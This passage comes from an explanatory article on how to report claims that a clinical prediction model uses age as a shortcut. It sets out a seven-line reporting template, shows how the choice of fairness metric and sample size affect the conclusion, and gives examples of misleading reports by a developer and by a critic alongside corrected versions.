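A bare statement that Model B does or doesn't have a shortcut is therefore of little use to a reader, and existing guidelines don't settle what else to report. The *TRIPOD+AI statement*, which sets minimum reporting standards for clinical prediction models, emphasizes fairness throughout. But Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, find that it and similar guidelines treat fairness with "minimal specificity". They counted 63 fairness metrics in 42 studies,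 so "we tested for fairness" could refer to any of dozens of metrics.

Filling in seven lines would make a claim about a shortcut checkable. The right-hand column shows how the hospital might do this for Model B.

| Line | What to state | Example for Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | What makes the use of an attribute a shortcut | Age widens the fairness gap without considerably improving performance |
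| Permitted paths | Which causes of the association the model may use, and who decided | Higher risk through ageing, but no effect of referral habits |
| Deployment population | Where the model will be used, with disease rates by group | Half older; 40% of older and 10% of younger patients ill |
| Fairness metric | The measure and, if it needs one, the decision threshold | Difference in true positive rate at a 50% threshold |
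| Performance threshold | The gain that would justify using the attribute, fixed in advance | At least 3 fewer errors per 100 patients |
| Test | The comparison and its main assumption | Model B against a model without age; diagnoses assumed correct |
| Smallest detectable effect | The smallest true effect the test would probably find | 13 points of true positive rate; 2 points of accuracy |

With these entries, Model B has an 80-point gap and makes 5 fewer errors per 100 patients, so its use of age is not a shortcut. It would be a shortcut if the hospital had required 10 fewer errors per 100 patients.

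The choice of fairness metric can also reverse whether a model looks fair. Matos and colleagues argue that the field relies too much on metrics that need a decision threshold, and recommend comparing AUCs between groups to measure how well a model ranks patients. Model B's AUC is 0.80 for both older and younger patients. The 80-point gap in true positive rates appears at a threshold of 50% and disappears at 30%. Both metrics are valid, but a younger patient whom the hospital sends home because of the 50% threshold gets no benefit from the equal AUCs. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) choose the metric based on what happens after an alert. For sepsis, where delay can kill, they prioritize missed cases at a fixed rate of alarms.

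Authors are probably most likely to leave out the last line. Roy and colleagues point out that a clean audit has at least three explanations: there is no disparity, the audit looked at the wrong features, or the group was too small. For true positive rates, the relevant size is the number of people in the smaller group who have the disease. The hospital has 100 younger patients with the disease and 400 older ones. By the usual approximation, a test at the 5% significance level would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 13 percentage points. If the hospital tested only 200 patients, 10 of the younger ones would be ill, and the gap would have to be about 40 points for the same chance of detection.

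Small samples also make it harder to tell whether a gain meets the performance threshold. With 2,000 patients, the 95% confidence interval for Model B's five-point gain runs from about 3.4 to 6.6 points, entirely above the threshold of 3. With 200 patients, it would run from roughly 0 to 10, and the hospital couldn't tell whether the gain was large enough.

The method in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) certified a planted gap of 15 points in about 9% of runs at a subgroup size of 5, and in about 95% at a size of 120. The paper recommends calling a subgroup "unresolved" when the sample is too small, and looking for other evidence, such as which features the model uses and how the attribute affects the outcome. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) adds that a group of only a few people may never yield conclusive evidence, however large the gap.

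### Two misleading reports

A developer who wanted to sell Model B could write:

Model B does not use age as a shortcut. Its risk estimates are correct for older and younger patients, it ranks patients equally well in both groups, and it is 85% accurate.

The first sentence is true under one definition and the rest is simply true. A buyer would still never guess that the model finds no disease in younger patients. The report also leaves out the threshold, the relative cost of errors and the population. A corrected version could read:

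Model B relies on age no more than an optimal classifier would if 40% of older patients and 10% of younger patients have the disease, and a missed case is between 0.375 and 2.25 times as bad as a false alarm. At its 50% threshold, it detects 80% of cases in older patients and none in younger ones. In populations where more than 20% of younger patients have the disease, it is less accurate than a rule that uses only the sign.

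A critic could mislead readers in the other direction:

> Model B relies on an age shortcut. Its AUC falls from 0.864 to 0.80 among patients of the same age, and it misses every younger patient with the disease. The hospital should remove age from the model.

Both figures are right, but the fall in AUC shows only that age helps Model B to rank patients, which it would also do in a perfect model of risk. The missed cases result from combining correct estimates with a 50% threshold. Removing age would turn Model B into Model A, with less accurate risk estimates for both groups. The critic could fairly have written:

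Model B's predictions depend on age, which accounts for 0.064 of its AUC. Whether that is acceptable depends on why the disease is more common in older patients, which the hospital cannot determine from these data. If ageing itself raises the risk, the hospital can keep age in the model and lower the threshold to 30%. It would then find 80% of cases in both age groups, but would also raise 180 more false alarms among younger patients.
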